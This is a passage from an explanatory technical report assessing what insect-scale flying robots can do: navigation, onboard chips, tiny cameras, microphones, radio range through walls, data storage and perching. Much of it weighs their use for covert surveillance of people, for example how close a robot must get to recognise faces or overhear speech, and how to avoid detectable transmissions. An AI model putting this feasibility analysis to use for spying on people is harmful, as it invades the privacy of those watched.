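Here **p** is the drone's estimated position relative to home, *ψ* is its heading, and *R* rotates the result into the drone's own frame. For example, a drone 6 metres east of home and facing north gets the label "6 metres to the left". A small neural network learns from these pairs to estimate the way home from an image alone.

After this, the drone can fly far outside the area it has learned and head straight back by path integration. When path integration indicates that it has arrived, it switches to the network. It turns in the direction the network gives, flies a short step, takes another image and repeats the process. This can work even when the network's estimates are quite poor, because a short step brings the drone closer to home as long as its direction is less than 90 degrees off.

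Ou and colleagues used two networks, of 3.4 and 42.3 kilobytes. All 17 flights of 30 to 110 metres ended within half a metre of home. So did seven of the ten flights of 200 to 600 metres, which took place over open ground where sun glare and wind made the images harder to use. With only ten flights, the true success rate for these longer distances could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

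The drone ran these small networks on a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer much larger than an insect-scale robot could carry. It weighs about 46 grams and draws several watts. The group trained most of the networks on a laptop, although training on the drone also worked in a 10-by-10-metre arena. The images are also too large for a smaller computer such as the Crazyflie's chip. At one byte per colour value, each input image fills about 1 megabyte, five times that chip's memory. Ou and colleagues think that a microcontroller could run the networks. That seems achievable with smaller images, since van Dijk's drone managed with far less detail.

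A referee quoted in the *Peer Review File* asked what saving this much storage achieves in practice, when a cheap memory card holds far more than any of these maps. For most drones it probably achieves little, and the saving in processing matters more. But even a microSD card weighs about a quarter of a gram, a fifth of the MIT robot's weight.

Both Delft methods return a robot to a place it has already been. On the way out, the drones followed routes the researchers had programmed. A robot sent to watch someone in an unfamiliar building would still need a pilot, a map or some other way to find the right room.

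Insect-scale robots also have much worse path integration. In the model Ou and colleagues fitted to their drone, the heading error averaged 5 degrees after 100 seconds. The MIT robot's estimate of its orientation drifts by about 1.2 degrees every second. If that drift were steady and entirely in heading, a robot flying 10 metres at 68 centimetres a second would end up about 1.5 metres off target. At 20 centimetres a second, the top speed of the fully onboard flight, it would miss by about 5 metres, probably too far for a stored view to help.

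A compass would reduce this problem. In the Delft simulations, a drone without a compass had to learn 3.84 percent of its total flight area to catch 99 percent of its returns, compared with 0.24 percent for a more accurate system with a compass. The RoboBee has already flown with a 22-milligram magnetometer, so the sensor itself can be light enough for a robot that small.

### Avoiding obstacles and recognising a target

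Simple obstacle avoidance takes very little computing. *Robust and Efficient Depth-based Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Miniaturized UAVs* (2022) describes a Crazyflie drone with a sensor that measures 64 distances at once. The program checked them 15 times a second, using 0.3 percent of the processor's capacity, and the drone reliably avoided obstacles indoors at half a metre a second. Hsiao and colleagues suggest adding distance sensors to the sides of the MIT robot. The one it already carries weighs 13 milligrams, so the robot could carry a few more.

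Recognising a person or an object takes far more computing. A neural network multiplies and adds millions of numbers for each image, and an ordinary microcontroller performs fewer than half a billion operations a second on about 100 milliwatts. The GAP8, a chip with eight small parallel cores, can perform up to 20 billion a second on 86 milliwatts, according to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*. It uses less power than the Jetson TX2, a 7.5-watt computer for larger drones, mainly because it performs fewer operations a second. The two perform roughly the same number of operations per watt, although their figures refer to different kinds of arithmetic.

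PULP-Frontnet, a network for the GAP8, processes up to 135 images a second. It estimates where a person is relative to the drone so that the drone can follow and keep facing them, but it does not identify the person. Engineers usually have to convert such a network's weights to small whole numbers to fit it on the chip. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* describes the difficult hand-tuning that can follow.

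The table compares some of the chips in use or under study. The last column divides power by frame rate.

| Chip | Task | Power (mW) | Results per second | Energy per result (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP8 | locating a person | 86 | up to 135 | 0.64 |
| Navion | tracking the drone's own motion from stereo images | 24 | up to 171 | 0.14 |
| Loihi | estimating motion from an event camera | about 950 | 200 | 4.8 |
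| GAP9 | learning a 3D model of a scene | 60 | – | – |

Navion uses so little power because its circuits do only one job, which is tracking motion. It does not recognise places, so its position estimate drifts. The GAP9 is more flexible. *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026) describes using it on a 27-gram Crazyflie to train a small network that represents a scene in three dimensions, work that normally takes a powerful graphics processor.

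Loihi is a neuromorphic processor, a chip whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses and compute mostly when a pulse arrives. It pairs well with an event camera, whose pixels send a signal only when the brightness changes. A still scene produces almost no data, and the camera can register a change within microseconds. These properties suit fast flyers, although a robot's vibration would make the camera register changes constantly.

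In 2024, a Delft group flew a drone with an event camera and Loihi, a neuromorphic chip. Running the network added only 7 to 12 milliwatts, but the chip used 940 milliwatts when idle. Kraken, another neuromorphic chip, typically uses about 300 milliwatts, more than twice as much as all the electronics on the MIT robot. Neuromorphic vision may eventually be the best choice for very small robots, but for now its power savings are clearer in the network than in the complete system.

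### The lightest flyers that navigate by themselves

The Fünfliber, an 18-gram Swiss quadcopter from 2021, held the record for onboard sensing and computing before the MIT robot. It is 7.2 centimetres across. A single low-power chip controls its flight on 9 milliwatts and can also run a navigation network at up to 18 images a second. At that rate, the electronics draw 271 milliwatts in total.

The MIT robot is far lighter, but it can do much less by itself. The table lists what it and several nano-drones have done without outside sensors or computers.

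| Flyer | Mass (g) | What it did with onboard sensing and computing |
|---|---|---|
| MIT robot | 1.29 | hovered and flew between two preset points, with power from a wire |
| Fünfliber | 18 | controlled its flight and ran a navigation network |
| AirPulse | 26 | held its pitch and heading while climbing and turning |
| Crazyflie with distance sensor | 35 | avoided obstacles indoors |
| Crazyflie with panoramic camera | 56 | retraced a 56-metre route |

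*A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* covers stability and steering but not navigation, so its robot, AirPulse, does not count as self-navigating. When van Dijk and colleagues published their work in 2024, the 56-gram Crazyflie was the lightest robot to have navigated by vision, at least as they define navigation, which is finding the way back along a route.

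Guido de Croon, a senior researcher on both Delft projects, says in Scientific American's *Tiny robot drones learn to navigate the world like honeybees* that Bee-Nav would easily fit on a smaller drone of 50 or even 30 grams. He thinks that building a bee-sized drone would first require solving other problems, such as making smaller batteries. In the same article, the engineer Sean Humbert notes that a drone using Bee-Nav in a cluttered place would also need to avoid obstacles and plan around them.

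### A computing budget for a 2-watt robot

Hsiao and colleagues limit sensing and computing to 10 percent of a robot's power, or 200 milliwatts for a robot that uses 2 watts. The MIT robot's electronics already use up to 120 milliwatts, which leaves as little as 80 for vision.

A GAP8 chip uses 0.64 millijoules per image to run a person-locating network, so 80 milliwatts would let it process about 125 images a second, not counting the camera. Two images a second would be enough for the planner that Hsiao and colleagues have in mind, and at that rate the same power could run a network that needs about 60 times as many operations per image. Such a network would probably exceed the chip's 512 kilobytes of memory, which could hold only about half a million one-byte weights, with no room left for the image. For comparison, a fruit fly's brain has about 50 million connections.

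Useful vision therefore fits within the power budget. Each image uses about as much energy as hovering for a third of a millisecond, or a tenth of a wingbeat.

Carrying the added weight takes more power than the computing. The MIT robot lifts 0.63 grams per watt, so an extra 100 milligrams of chip, camera and circuit board would take about 160 milliwatts to carry, twice the vision budget. Keeping the added weight to 100 milligrams would be hard, because the robot's optical-flow sensor alone weighs 90. Weight also matters more than computing on a Crazyflie, where the electronics on the 4.4-gram GAP8 add-on board raise the drone's electricity use by only about 1.5 percent, but the board's weight cuts the flight time from about 440 seconds to 340.

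Energy for flight is a tighter limit than computing. If the MIT robot's sensing and computing package weighed nothing and used no power, the robot could fly only about 30 percent longer on the same energy. With muscles and electronics as efficient as the RoboBee X-Wing's, it could fly about five times as long on that energy.

Computing takes a larger share of a smaller robot's power. The X-Wing flies on 110 to 120 milliwatts, so the 10 percent limit is about 12 milliwatts. The lightweight TinySense package uses about 15 milliwatts for flight sensing alone. Adding ten images a second would bring the total to about 21 milliwatts, if the vision chip used no power between images. That is well over the limit, but flight would still use about 84 percent of the robot's energy.

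### What better AI could change

Further progress in AI would help, because better small networks could recognise more with the same memory, cope with worse images and correct more of the drift in a robot's position estimate. But it would do little to reduce the total power the robot needs, because the computer uses only 6 percent as much power as the muscles.

The most capable AI models are far too large to run on board. Even a language model with a billion weights, small by current standards, takes about 500 megabytes when each weight is compressed to 4 bits, which is roughly a thousand times the memory of a GAP8.

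A robot can use a large model without carrying it by sending images to a computer elsewhere. *NanoCockpit* describes a Crazyflie drone with one chip that keeps it stable, a second that handles the camera and can run a small network, and a Wi-Fi chip that can send images to a remote computer. A large model there could describe a scene, read a document in view or search hours of recordings. It could do much of this after the flight, so a robot that brought its data home would not need a live connection. For surveillance, a large model's analysis may matter more than anything a small network can do on board, because it reduces the number of people needed to review the recordings.

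A large model on a remote computer could also replace the human pilot without adding a heavier processor to the robot, as long as the robot could carry a suitable camera and the radio link held. The MIT robot's stabilising program runs 480 times a second and cannot tolerate the delay of a distant computer, but a planner that makes one or two decisions a second can tolerate some delay. The robot would still have to stay in the air while it waited for instructions. AI may help engineers design better batteries and artificial muscles, but a better program would not make an existing robot fly much longer.

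## Recording images and sound and sending them back

A robot that steadies itself already carries sensors, but they record little that would interest a spy. The optical-flow sensor comes closest to a camera, but it keeps little of the picture. In the TinySense package, for example, the camera chip takes 160-by-120-pixel images 100 times a second. The processor keeps every fourth pixel in each direction and compares successive images to calculate two numbers, the speed of the scene along each axis. Yu and colleagues did this calculation on board to reduce the data the package had to send by Bluetooth.

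The same chip could send whole pictures, but to be useful for surveillance it would need a lens suited to distant objects, a view of the room instead of the floor, and a radio or memory that could handle far more data.

### How much detail a small camera can see

Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens blurs a point into a small disc. The smallest angle that a lens can resolve is about

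*θ* = 1.22 *λ*/*D*

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *D* is the diameter of the lens. For green light (0.55 thousandths of a millimetre) and a 1-millimetre lens, the angle is 0.00067 radians, or 0.04 degrees. At a distance of 5 metres, that angle spans 3.4 millimetres, which is fine enough to distinguish a person's upper and lower eyelids.

Few cameras this small have enough pixels to use that detail. If a camera spreads 160 pixels over a 60-degree view, each pixel covers 0.375 degrees, or 3.3 centimetres at 5 metres. That is ten times coarser than the lens's limit. A face about 16 centimetres wide would span five pixels, and a standing adult would be about 50 pixels tall. Such an image could show how many people are in a room and roughly where they are. To read ordinary print, the camera would have to be about 4 centimetres from the page.

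The table shows the effect of adding pixels over the same 60-degree view, assuming the subject's pupils are 6.3 centimetres apart. The last column gives the lens diameter at which diffraction blur is as wide as one pixel.

| Pixels across the image | Width of one pixel at 5 m (cm) | Pixels between the eyes at 5 m | Smallest useful lens (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 320 | 1.6 | 4 | 0.2 |
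| 640 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 1,280 | 0.4 | 15 | 0.8 |
| 5,300 | 0.1 | 64 | 3.4 |

A 1-millimetre lens therefore becomes the tighter limit only when the image is more than roughly 1,560 pixels across. In practice, lenses are larger than the minimum because they must also collect enough light.

### How many pixels it takes to recognise a face

Specialists measure the resolution of a face by the number of pixels between the pupils. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) tested how far this number can fall before recognition fails. They showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of police photographs, one sharp and one at reduced resolution, and asked whether the two showed the same person. They also ran the pairs through face-recognition software.

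With 10 pixels between the eyes, the software was right 95.3 percent of the time, but with 5 pixels its accuracy dropped to 26.6 percent. People did much worse at most resolutions. They scored 66.2 percent at 30 pixels, 50.7 percent at 10 and 35.9 percent at 5. (Scores could fall below half because participants could also answer "unsure".)

At 5 metres, the 160-pixel camera provides only two pixels between the eyes, fewer than the lowest number in the test. To provide ten, it would have to come within about a metre or, if it stayed at 5 metres, have about 830 pixels across.

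Even ten pixels is probably too few outside the laboratory. The photographs were well lit and taken from the front, and the software only had to compare two images, not search a database of millions. Merino and colleagues cite forensic guidance that such systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Reaching that range from 5 metres would take at least 5,300 pixels across the image and a lens more than 3 millimetres wide.

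Better software can somewhat lower the resolution needed to recognise a face. *Low-Resolution Object Recognition with Cross-Resolution Relational Contrastive Distillation* (2024) reports that standard face-recognition models lose much of their accuracy on images of 16 by 16 pixels, and that a specially trained network does better. But a face that fills such an image is 16 pixels wide, about three times the width in pixels that the example camera captures at 5 metres.

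A lens with a narrower view would put more pixels on the face. If the 160 pixels covered only about 12 degrees, ten would fall between the eyes at 5 metres, but the robot would have to aim much more precisely. The MIT robot's heading may drift by as much as 1.2 degrees a second, which would move a subject from the centre of the picture to its edge in about five seconds.

A viewer who knows the subject may recognise their build, clothes or walk in an image too poor to match strangers' faces. Poor images can also do harm by seeming more informative than they are. With five pixels between the eyes, participants' average certainty was still 70.7 percent. Merino and colleagues describe a wrongful arrest in Detroit that began with surveillance stills of low pixel density. Facial recognition software returned 243 candidates, and an analyst chose the ninth, an expired driving licence photo of the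 wrong man.

### The beetle camera

In 2020, engineers at the University of Washington described in *Science Robotics* a wireless camera light enough for a walking beetle or a very small robot to carry. *A GoPro for beetles* (McQuate, 2020) is the university's announcement, and *Creating the Internet of Biological and Bioinspired Things* (Iyer, 2021) describes the camera in full.

The camera and its radio weighed 84 milligrams and sent greyscale images of 160 by 120 pixels. A phone could receive the images from 45 metres away, and a receiver with a directional antenna from 120 metres. The camera ran for 307 minutes at one frame a second, using 4.4 milliwatts, and for 130 minutes at five frames a second, using 18 milliwatts. When it sent images only after the beetle had moved, it ran for about six hours.

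The camera's 84 milligrams do not include a battery. Running at 18 milliwatts for 130 minutes takes about 140 joules. At the 450 joules per gram used in earlier estimates, that would require a battery of about 0.3 grams, almost four times the camera's weight.

The beetle camera was still a large advance on earlier equipment. According to Iyer, the camera system on the 3-gram DelFly Micro weighed more than a gram, and its camera alone used 200 milliwatts. The beetle camera saved mass and power partly by omitting colour and reducing resolution and frame rate.

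The lightest version had a 4.8-milligram lens best suited to nearby objects. A 20-milligram lens gave a better view of people and buildings, and would bring the camera and radio to about 100 milligrams. The engineers also built an arm that turned the camera through 60 degrees, so it could cover a wide area without a wide-angle lens. The arm weighed 35 milligrams, but the circuit that supplied its high voltage weighed another 96 milligrams. On a small ground robot, turning the camera took 26 to 84 times less energy than turning the whole robot.

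The MIT robot has enough spare lift for a camera like this. At 0.63 grams of lift per watt, carrying the camera's 84 milligrams would take about 130 milliwatts, seven times the power the camera uses at five frames a second. The RoboBee X-Wing could carry only about 70 milligrams, too little for this camera. In 2021, Iyer wrote that flying micro-robots still lacked wireless video.

*Design of a bioinspired robophysical antenna for insect-scale tactile perception and navigation* (2025) calls vision impractical for robots under 2 grams because of the mass, power and computing it requires. That is reasonable for robots that navigate by vision, but the beetle camera shows that a robot can transmit images and leave most of the computing to the receiver.

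### Newer cameras and flat lenses

Cameras can be much smaller than the one on the beetle. OMNIVISION (2019) announced that its new image sensor, 0.575 millimetres on a side, held the Guinness record for the smallest on sale. The camera module, which includes a lens, is 0.65 millimetres wide, so it probably weighs about a milligram. Machine Design reports that it captures 200 by 200 pixel images up to 30 times a second and uses 25 milliwatts.

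The module is designed for looking inside the body and focuses only on objects 3 to 30 millimetres away. With its 120-degree view, each pixel would cover roughly 4 to 5 centimetres at 5 metres, which is coarser than in the earlier example. The module shows that a camera's size need not be an obstacle, but a version for watching a room would need different optics and more pixels.

Flat lenses could make the optics smaller. One type, the metalens, is a thin sheet covered with structures smaller than a wavelength of light, which bend light in place of curved glass. *Neural Nano-Optics for High-quality Thin Lens Imaging* (2021) describes a full-colour imager that uses a metalens half a millimetre wide and a neural network to reconstruct the picture. *Thin On-Sensor Nanophotonic Array Cameras* (2023) lists that design's drawbacks, including a 40-degree field of view, a resolution of only a few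 thousand pixels and heavy computation.

Progress since then has been gradual. *Collaborative On-Sensor Array Cameras* (2025) describes an array of flat lenses on the cover glass of an image sensor that gives better pictures than earlier metalenses, but says the image quality of very thin metalens cameras is "still far from being competitive" with ordinary lenses. *Information-optimized color metalenses for camera imaging* (2026) improved a design by changing only the widths of its microscopic pillars. In simulation, this reduced the squared error of the reconstructed picture by 25.5 percent.

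A flat lens does not always make the whole camera light. *Ultracompact Wide-FOV Near-infrared Camera with Wafer-level Manufactured Meta-Aspheric Lens* (2025) describes a camera that combines a flat metalens with a conventional curved lens to get a 101.5-degree view. The optics are 3.39 millimetres long and have a volume of 0.02 cubic centimetres. If they were solid plastic or glass, they would weigh roughly 20 to 50 milligrams, several times as much as the beetle camera's small lens.

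A camera can also work without a lens. In 2024, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology announced an artificial compound eye that uses an array of pinholes (HKUST, 2024). Mounted on a drone, it tracked a moving four-legged robot. Its developer, Professor Fan, expects it to complement ordinary cameras rather than fully replace them. Pinholes let in little light, and Iyer estimates that a pinhole version of the beetle camera would need about 100,000 lux, the brightness of direct sun.

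The lens accounted for only 4.8 of the beetle camera's 84 milligrams. The radio board weighed 60 milligrams, although the radio chip itself weighed only 6.8 milligrams. Lighter electronics and more pixels would therefore help a small robot more than a flatter lens would.

### Blur from the robot's own motion

A camera also needs a steady robot, and a sharper camera is useful only if the robot holds it more steadily. Indoors, a small lens often needs an exposure of about a hundredth of a second. If the robot rocked by half a degree to each side ten times a second, the picture could shift by 0.3 degrees during one exposure. That shift is less than one pixel for the 160-pixel camera but almost seven pixels for a 1,280-pixel one.

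Vibration can also make straight edges look wavy in images from cameras with a rolling shutter, because these cameras record the rows of an image one after another. This distorted the images when Iyer's group mounted the beetle camera on a ground robot driven by vibration motors. They had to stop the robot before each picture, which reduced its average speed from 3.5 to 2.24 centimetres a second at one frame a second. A flying robot could not do the same, because it has to keep beating its wings to stay in the air.

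Yu and colleagues avoided this distortion in TinySense with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once but does not prevent ordinary blur. TinySense's camera chip and lens weigh 44 milligrams, compared with 24 milligrams for the beetle camera's.

### Sound

Microphones are easier to carry than cameras. Mass-produced ones for phones and earbuds typically weigh about 10 to 30 milligrams and use 0.1 to 1 milliwatt. They work in the dark and do not have to point at the person speaking. However, a small robot cannot easily single out one voice by direction, because sound at 1,000 cycles a second has a wavelength of 34 centimetres, several times the width of the robot.

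In flight, the wings would drown out most speech. Conversational speech produces a sound pressure of about 0.02 pascals at 1 metre and, without echoes, about 0.004 pascals at 5 metres. MIT's 750-milligram robot has to push on the air with a force equal to its weight, which averages 4.6 pascals over its 4-by-4-centimetre area. If only 1 percent of that reached the microphone as fluctuating pressure, it would be more than ten times as strong as speech from 5 metres away.

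Filtering could remove part of the noise. Wings beating 330 times a second produce tones at 330 hertz, 660, 990 and so on. These tones overlap with the frequencies of speech, so a filter that removes them also removes part of the voice. The turbulent air around the wings adds noise between the tones, and the vibrating body shakes the microphone directly. Software can often recover speech about as loud as the background, but recovering speech at a tenth of the background's sound pressure is far harder.

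Once the robot lands and stops its wings, it makes none of this noise and uses almost no power. Telephone-quality speech takes 64,000 bits a second without further compression. Sending it over a radio link like the beetle camera's would take about 1.3 milliwatts, so a microphone, radio and simple processor might together run on 3 milliwatts. An MIT robot hovering with the beetle camera would use about 2.3 watts, more than 700 times as much.

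An hour of listening would take about 11 joules, or 24 milligrams of battery at 450 joules per gram. An hour of hovering with the camera would take more than 8,000 joules, or over 18 grams of battery. Very small cells store less energy per gram, but the difference between the two tasks is so large that this matters little.

A stationary microphone still has to be close to the person speaking. At 5 metres, quiet speech can be about as loud as the background noise of an ordinary room, and ventilation or other conversations may cover it.

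### The cost of sending pictures by radio

The power a radio needs is roughly its energy per bit multiplied by the number of bits it sends each second. One image from the beetle camera has 19,200 pixels, or 153,600 bits at 8 bits per pixel, so sending five images a second requires 768,000 bits per second. The Bluetooth radio used about 16 milliwatts, which at that rate is about 21 billionths of a joule per bit. Over an hour, the camera would send about 346 megabytes.

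Higher resolution quickly exceeds what this link can carry, because the data grows with the square of the image width. The radio could deliver at most 1.4 million bits a second, so an uncompressed greyscale image of 1,280 by 960 pixels would take seven seconds to send. Sending it would use only 0.2 joules, about as much as the MIT robot's muscles use in a tenth of a second. A small robot could therefore send an occasional sharp still picture much more easily than sharp video.

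Naderiparizi, Hessar and colleagues calculate in *Towards Battery-Free HD Video Streaming* that uncompressed black-and-white high-definition video at 60 frames a second produces 442 million bits a second. Sending this video at the beetle camera's energy per bit would take more than 9 watts.

Compression reduces the data to send but takes computing power. Iyer's group found that standard JPEG compression on the beetle camera's processor took more time and power than sending the raw images. A dedicated compression circuit could change that. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) tests ways to compress a face image to about a kilobyte while keeping it recognisable. The radio could send that much in 6 milliseconds. However, these methods start with an image 112 pixels across, and the 160-pixel camera would have to be about 20 centimetres away to capture a face at that size.

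The receiver can also do some of the image processing. *NeuriCam* (2022) describes a camera that takes mostly low-resolution greyscale video, with an occasional sharp colour frame. A neural network at the receiver combines them into colour video of 640 by 480 pixels. The table compares this camera with other wireless cameras in the same paper.

| Camera | Power (mW) | Image size | Frames per second | Sends by |
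|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backscatter video camera | 2.4 | 112 × 112, grey | 13 | reflected radio waves |
| Beetle camera | 4.4–18 | 160 × 120, grey | 1–5 | Bluetooth |
| NeuriCam | 85 | 640 × 480, colour | 15 | radio |
| Blink | 700–1,800 | 640 × 480 or more, colour | 7.5–30 | radio |

NeuriCam produces 48 times as many pixels a second as the beetle camera at its fastest and uses less than five times the power. Its cameras use only 5.8 of its 85 milliwatts. The full 85 milliwatts is small compared with the 2.04 watts that the MIT robot's muscles use, but the X-Wing flies on only 110 to 120 milliwatts.

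### Antennas, distance and walls

A simple antenna works best when its length is about a quarter of the radio wavelength. Bluetooth's wavelength is about 12.5 centimetres, so the ideal length is 3.1 centimetres, almost the width of the 750-milligram robot. The beetle camera used about 5 millimetres of wire, partly coiled, and lost some signal as a result. A higher frequency would allow a shorter antenna but would generally pass through walls less well.

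A better receiving antenna can make up for much of the loss. In open space, the signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a receiver that collects 6.3 times as much power should work about 2.5 times as far away. The directional antenna in Iyer's tests had roughly that advantage, which roughly matches the increase in range from 45 metres to 120.

Those distances are for a clear line of sight in a grassy field. A plasterboard partition may remove about half of the signal, and a thick concrete wall can remove 90 to 99 percent. A wall that let through a tenth of the signal would cut the 120-metre range to 38 metres and the phone's 45-metre range to 14 metres. If it let through a hundredth, the ranges would be 12 and 4.5 metres. The transmitter was about a centimetre above the ground in the tests, which probably shortened its range, so a robot on a shelf might transmit somewhat farther.

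A stronger transmitter could restore the range, but it would have to transmit ten times the power for each tenfold loss in a wall. For a robot inside a large building, a receiver in a nearby room may be more practical than one in the street.

### Reflecting a signal instead of generating one

A device can save most of the radio's power by using backscatter. A separate transmitter emits a steady radio wave, and the device sends data by using a switch to change how strongly its antenna reflects that wave. A receiver detects the changes and decodes the data. The device needs only enough power to operate the switch, because the transmitter supplies the signal's energy.

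*Ultra-low-power Wireless Streaming Cameras* (2017) describes a backscatter camera that sends up to 13 frames a second on 2.36 milliwatts. The paper puts ordinary digital video streaming at hundreds of milliwatts. The camera represents the brightness of each pixel by the length of a pulse, which avoids the power needed to turn the image into digital data. It uses about a thirteenth as much energy per pixel as the beetle camera.

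Its maximum range was 150 feet (about 46 metres), but that doesn't show how far it could send clear pictures. The signal is analogue, so radio noise appears directly in the image and gets worse with distance. Iyer says that backscatter cameras work over only about 5 metres before quality drops significantly, and that existing ones weigh tens of grams.

Distance weakens a backscatter signal twice, on the way to the device and on the way back. If the transmitter and receiver are in the same place, doubling the distance reduces the returning signal to a sixteenth. Someone also has to install a transmitter near the target, and its continuous signal is much stronger than the robot's.

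Backscatter would save a flying robot very little power. Eliminating the 16 milliwatts that the beetle camera's radio uses would cut the MIT robot's total power by less than 1 percent. A stationary robot that runs on a few milliwatts would benefit far more.

### Storing data and carrying it back

A robot that stores its recordings needs no radio link to its operator during the mission, so it can work behind walls that would block radio, and it sends no transmission that someone could detect. A memory chip weighing tens of milligrams can hold 16 megabytes. That is less than three minutes of the beetle camera's raw images at five frames a second, but more than four hours of speech compressed to 8,000 bits a second. A microSD card could hold far more than the robot would ever record, but it weighs a quarter of a gram, and the MIT robot would need about 0.4 watts to keep it in the air.

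Storing a recording on the robot does not always use less energy than transmitting it. Writing a bit to flash memory can take anywhere from much less energy than sending it by the beetle camera's radio to about the same amount, depending on the chip. Flying the recording back takes much more. To fly 10 metres at 68 centimetres a second, the MIT robot's muscles would need about 30 joules, as much as the beetle camera's radio would use in half an hour of continuous transmission. The robot also has to save enough energy for the return flight and find its way back, and if it crashes, the operator loses the recording as well as the robot.

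The two methods can work together. Iyer's group also built sensor packages for live bumblebees that could store readings during the day and upload them by backscatter at the hive, where a range of a few metres was enough. The packages recorded temperature, humidity and light, and each reading with its location took 4 bytes. At the packages' upload speed of 1,000 bits a second, one image from the beetle camera would take more than two and a half minutes to send.

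## Robots that perch, crawl or wait instead of flying

An insect-scale robot uses about 0.02 watts to several watts while flying. A sleeping microcontroller that runs only a timer needs a few microwatts (millionths of a watt). A robot that lands and stops its wings can therefore work for hours on the energy that would keep it in the air for a few seconds.

### A worked duty cycle

Engineers call the split between activity and rest a duty cycle. If a robot carries energy *E*, flies for a total time *t*₁ at power *P*₁ and then listens at power *P*₂, it can listen for

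*t*₂ = (*E* − *P*₁*t*₁)/*P*₂

The 2.5-gram robot imagined earlier, an MIT machine with its own battery, would carry 338 joules and draw 5.6 watts in flight. A stationary microphone, radio and simple processor might run on 3 milliwatts. At that power, 31 minutes of listening would use as much energy as one second of flight.

| Total flight time (s) | Distance at 68 cm/s (m) | Energy left (J) | Listening time (h) |
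|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 254 | 23.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 170 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 34 | 58 | 5.4 |
| 60 | 41 | 2 | 0.2 |

A robot that has to fly home can go only half as far. If it flies for 30 seconds, it uses an average of 6 milliwatts over the whole outing, about a thousandth of the power it uses in the air. It could last even longer if most of its electronics stayed in sleep mode until needed. If it listened for two hours a day and used 10 microwatts the rest of the time, 170 joules would last about a week.

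These figures depend on a battery that does not yet exist. It would need to deliver 7.5 watts per gram during flight and be light enough for this robot to carry. Perching greatly extends the working life of a robot that can take off on its own battery, but it does not help a robot take off.

The flight home is also harder than the flight out, because a partly drained battery delivers less voltage under load. *An Insect-Scale Untethered Piezoelectric Robot with Multiple Biomimetic Features* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawling robot from Harbin Institute of Technology that ran for 70 minutes on a 200 milliamp-hour battery but only 15 minutes on one with half the capacity. The smaller battery still held energy when its voltage fell below the 3.3 volts the robot needed. A flying robot that had listened all day might likewise have enough energy to get home but too little voltage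 to take off.

Once it has landed, the robot does the same job as a recorder left by hand, but it also carries wings and muscles that don't help it record. Its one advantage over the recorder is that nobody had to enter the room to place it.

### Hanging from a ceiling

*Perching and Takeoff of a Robotic Insect on Overhangs* (Graule, Chirarattananon and colleagues, 2016) describes an 84-milligram Harvard robot that can hang from a surface above it. A thin patch on top of the robot contains two interleaved sets of copper electrodes with 1,000 volts between them. Their charges draw opposite charges to the surface above, and the two layers attract each other. When the voltage is switched off, the charges in that surface recombine and the robot comes free without a jerk. The patch needs neither glue nor a rough or magnetic surface.

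The attraction is weak, but it is enough to hold such a light robot. On the worst of the test materials, which included glass, steel, plywood and brick, it was 15.6 pascals, about 1/6,500 of atmospheric pressure. At that strength, 0.63 square centimetres of patch can hold the robot and patch, which together weigh about 100 milligrams. The group used 1.7 square centimetres to allow for dirt, damp and rough surfaces. After 35 cycles of attachment and release without cleaning, adhesion on glass had dropped by less than 30 percent.

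This would be harder for heavier robots, because weight grows faster with size than the area available for a patch. The 1.29-gram MIT robot would need a patch of at least 8 square centimetres, or 22 with the same safety margin. MIT's 750-milligram robot covers only 16 square centimetres.

The robot used at most 6.9 microwatts to stay perched and 19 milliwatts to fly, about 2,750 times as much. Neither figure includes losses from an onboard voltage converter, because the robot was powered through a wire. If a converter used 1 milliwatt just to maintain the 1,000 volts, flying would still take about 19 times as much power as perching.

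To land, the robot first hovered below the target until its position and tilt were steady. It then slowed as it rose, keeping its speed proportional to the remaining distance, as honeybees do. Near a ceiling the wings produced over 40 percent more lift, which made the last few millimetres hard to control. A soft foam tube under the patch therefore absorbed the impact and let the patch tilt to match the surface.

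The robot perched successfully in five of six attempts, on a leaf, glass and plywood, and twice took off again from the plywood. In the failed attempt, the leaf hid the robot from the motion-capture cameras and the system shut off its wings. The robot would not have these cameras outside a laboratory.

A ceiling would be a good place for a surveillance robot because it gives a clear view down and few people touch it. But the grip depends on a continuous voltage, so after its battery ran out, the robot would eventually fall to the floor, where someone could find it.

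### Landing on legs

Standing on a shelf or a leaf takes no power, but a flapping robot must first land without breaking. *RoboBee comes in for a landing*, an announcement from Harvard's engineering school, explains that air pushed down by the wings rebounds from the ground and destabilizes the robot. Earlier RoboBees therefore switched off just above the surface and dropped, which put their brittle piezoelectric actuators at risk.

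In 2025 the Harvard team gave the robot long, jointed legs modelled on a crane fly's, and a controller that slows it as it approaches. The legs absorb energy that would otherwise make the robot bounce and tumble. It landed on a leaf as well as on rigid surfaces, but its power and control still came from outside. No robot of this size, including the MIT one that landed on a sunflower, has yet used onboard power to land in a place it chose itself.

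### Gliding to save energy

A robot that starts from a height can glide some distance without flapping. In a steady glide, it travels the height lost multiplied by its ratio of lift to drag. *A grasshopper inspired glider*, an early paper from a Princeton University project, reports a ratio of 2.9. At that ratio, a glider released at 2.5 metres would travel about 7 metres. To fly that far at 68 centimetres a second, the imagined 2.5-gram robot would use about 60 joules, which is enough energy for five and a half hours of listening.

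The project's newer wings perform better. *From grasshoppers to gliders* (Lee, Zekry and colleagues, 2026) compared ridged wings like a real grasshopper's with simpler smooth ones. The ridged wing was the most efficient at shallow angles to the airflow but lost efficiency at steeper ones. The smooth wing worked well over a wide range of angles and gave more repeatable flights. According to Princeton Engineering's *Never mind how grasshoppers hop. These engineers watch them fly*, the glider performed about as well as real grasshoppers.

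The glider was an unpowered model with wings 5 to 10 centimetres wide, which the researchers launched across a laboratory and tracked with motion capture. They still have to add jumping and a way to unfold the wings. A robot would also have to gain height before it could glide, and it could not pause during the descent to look for a perch. Gliding is therefore most useful for extending a flight that a robot can already make.

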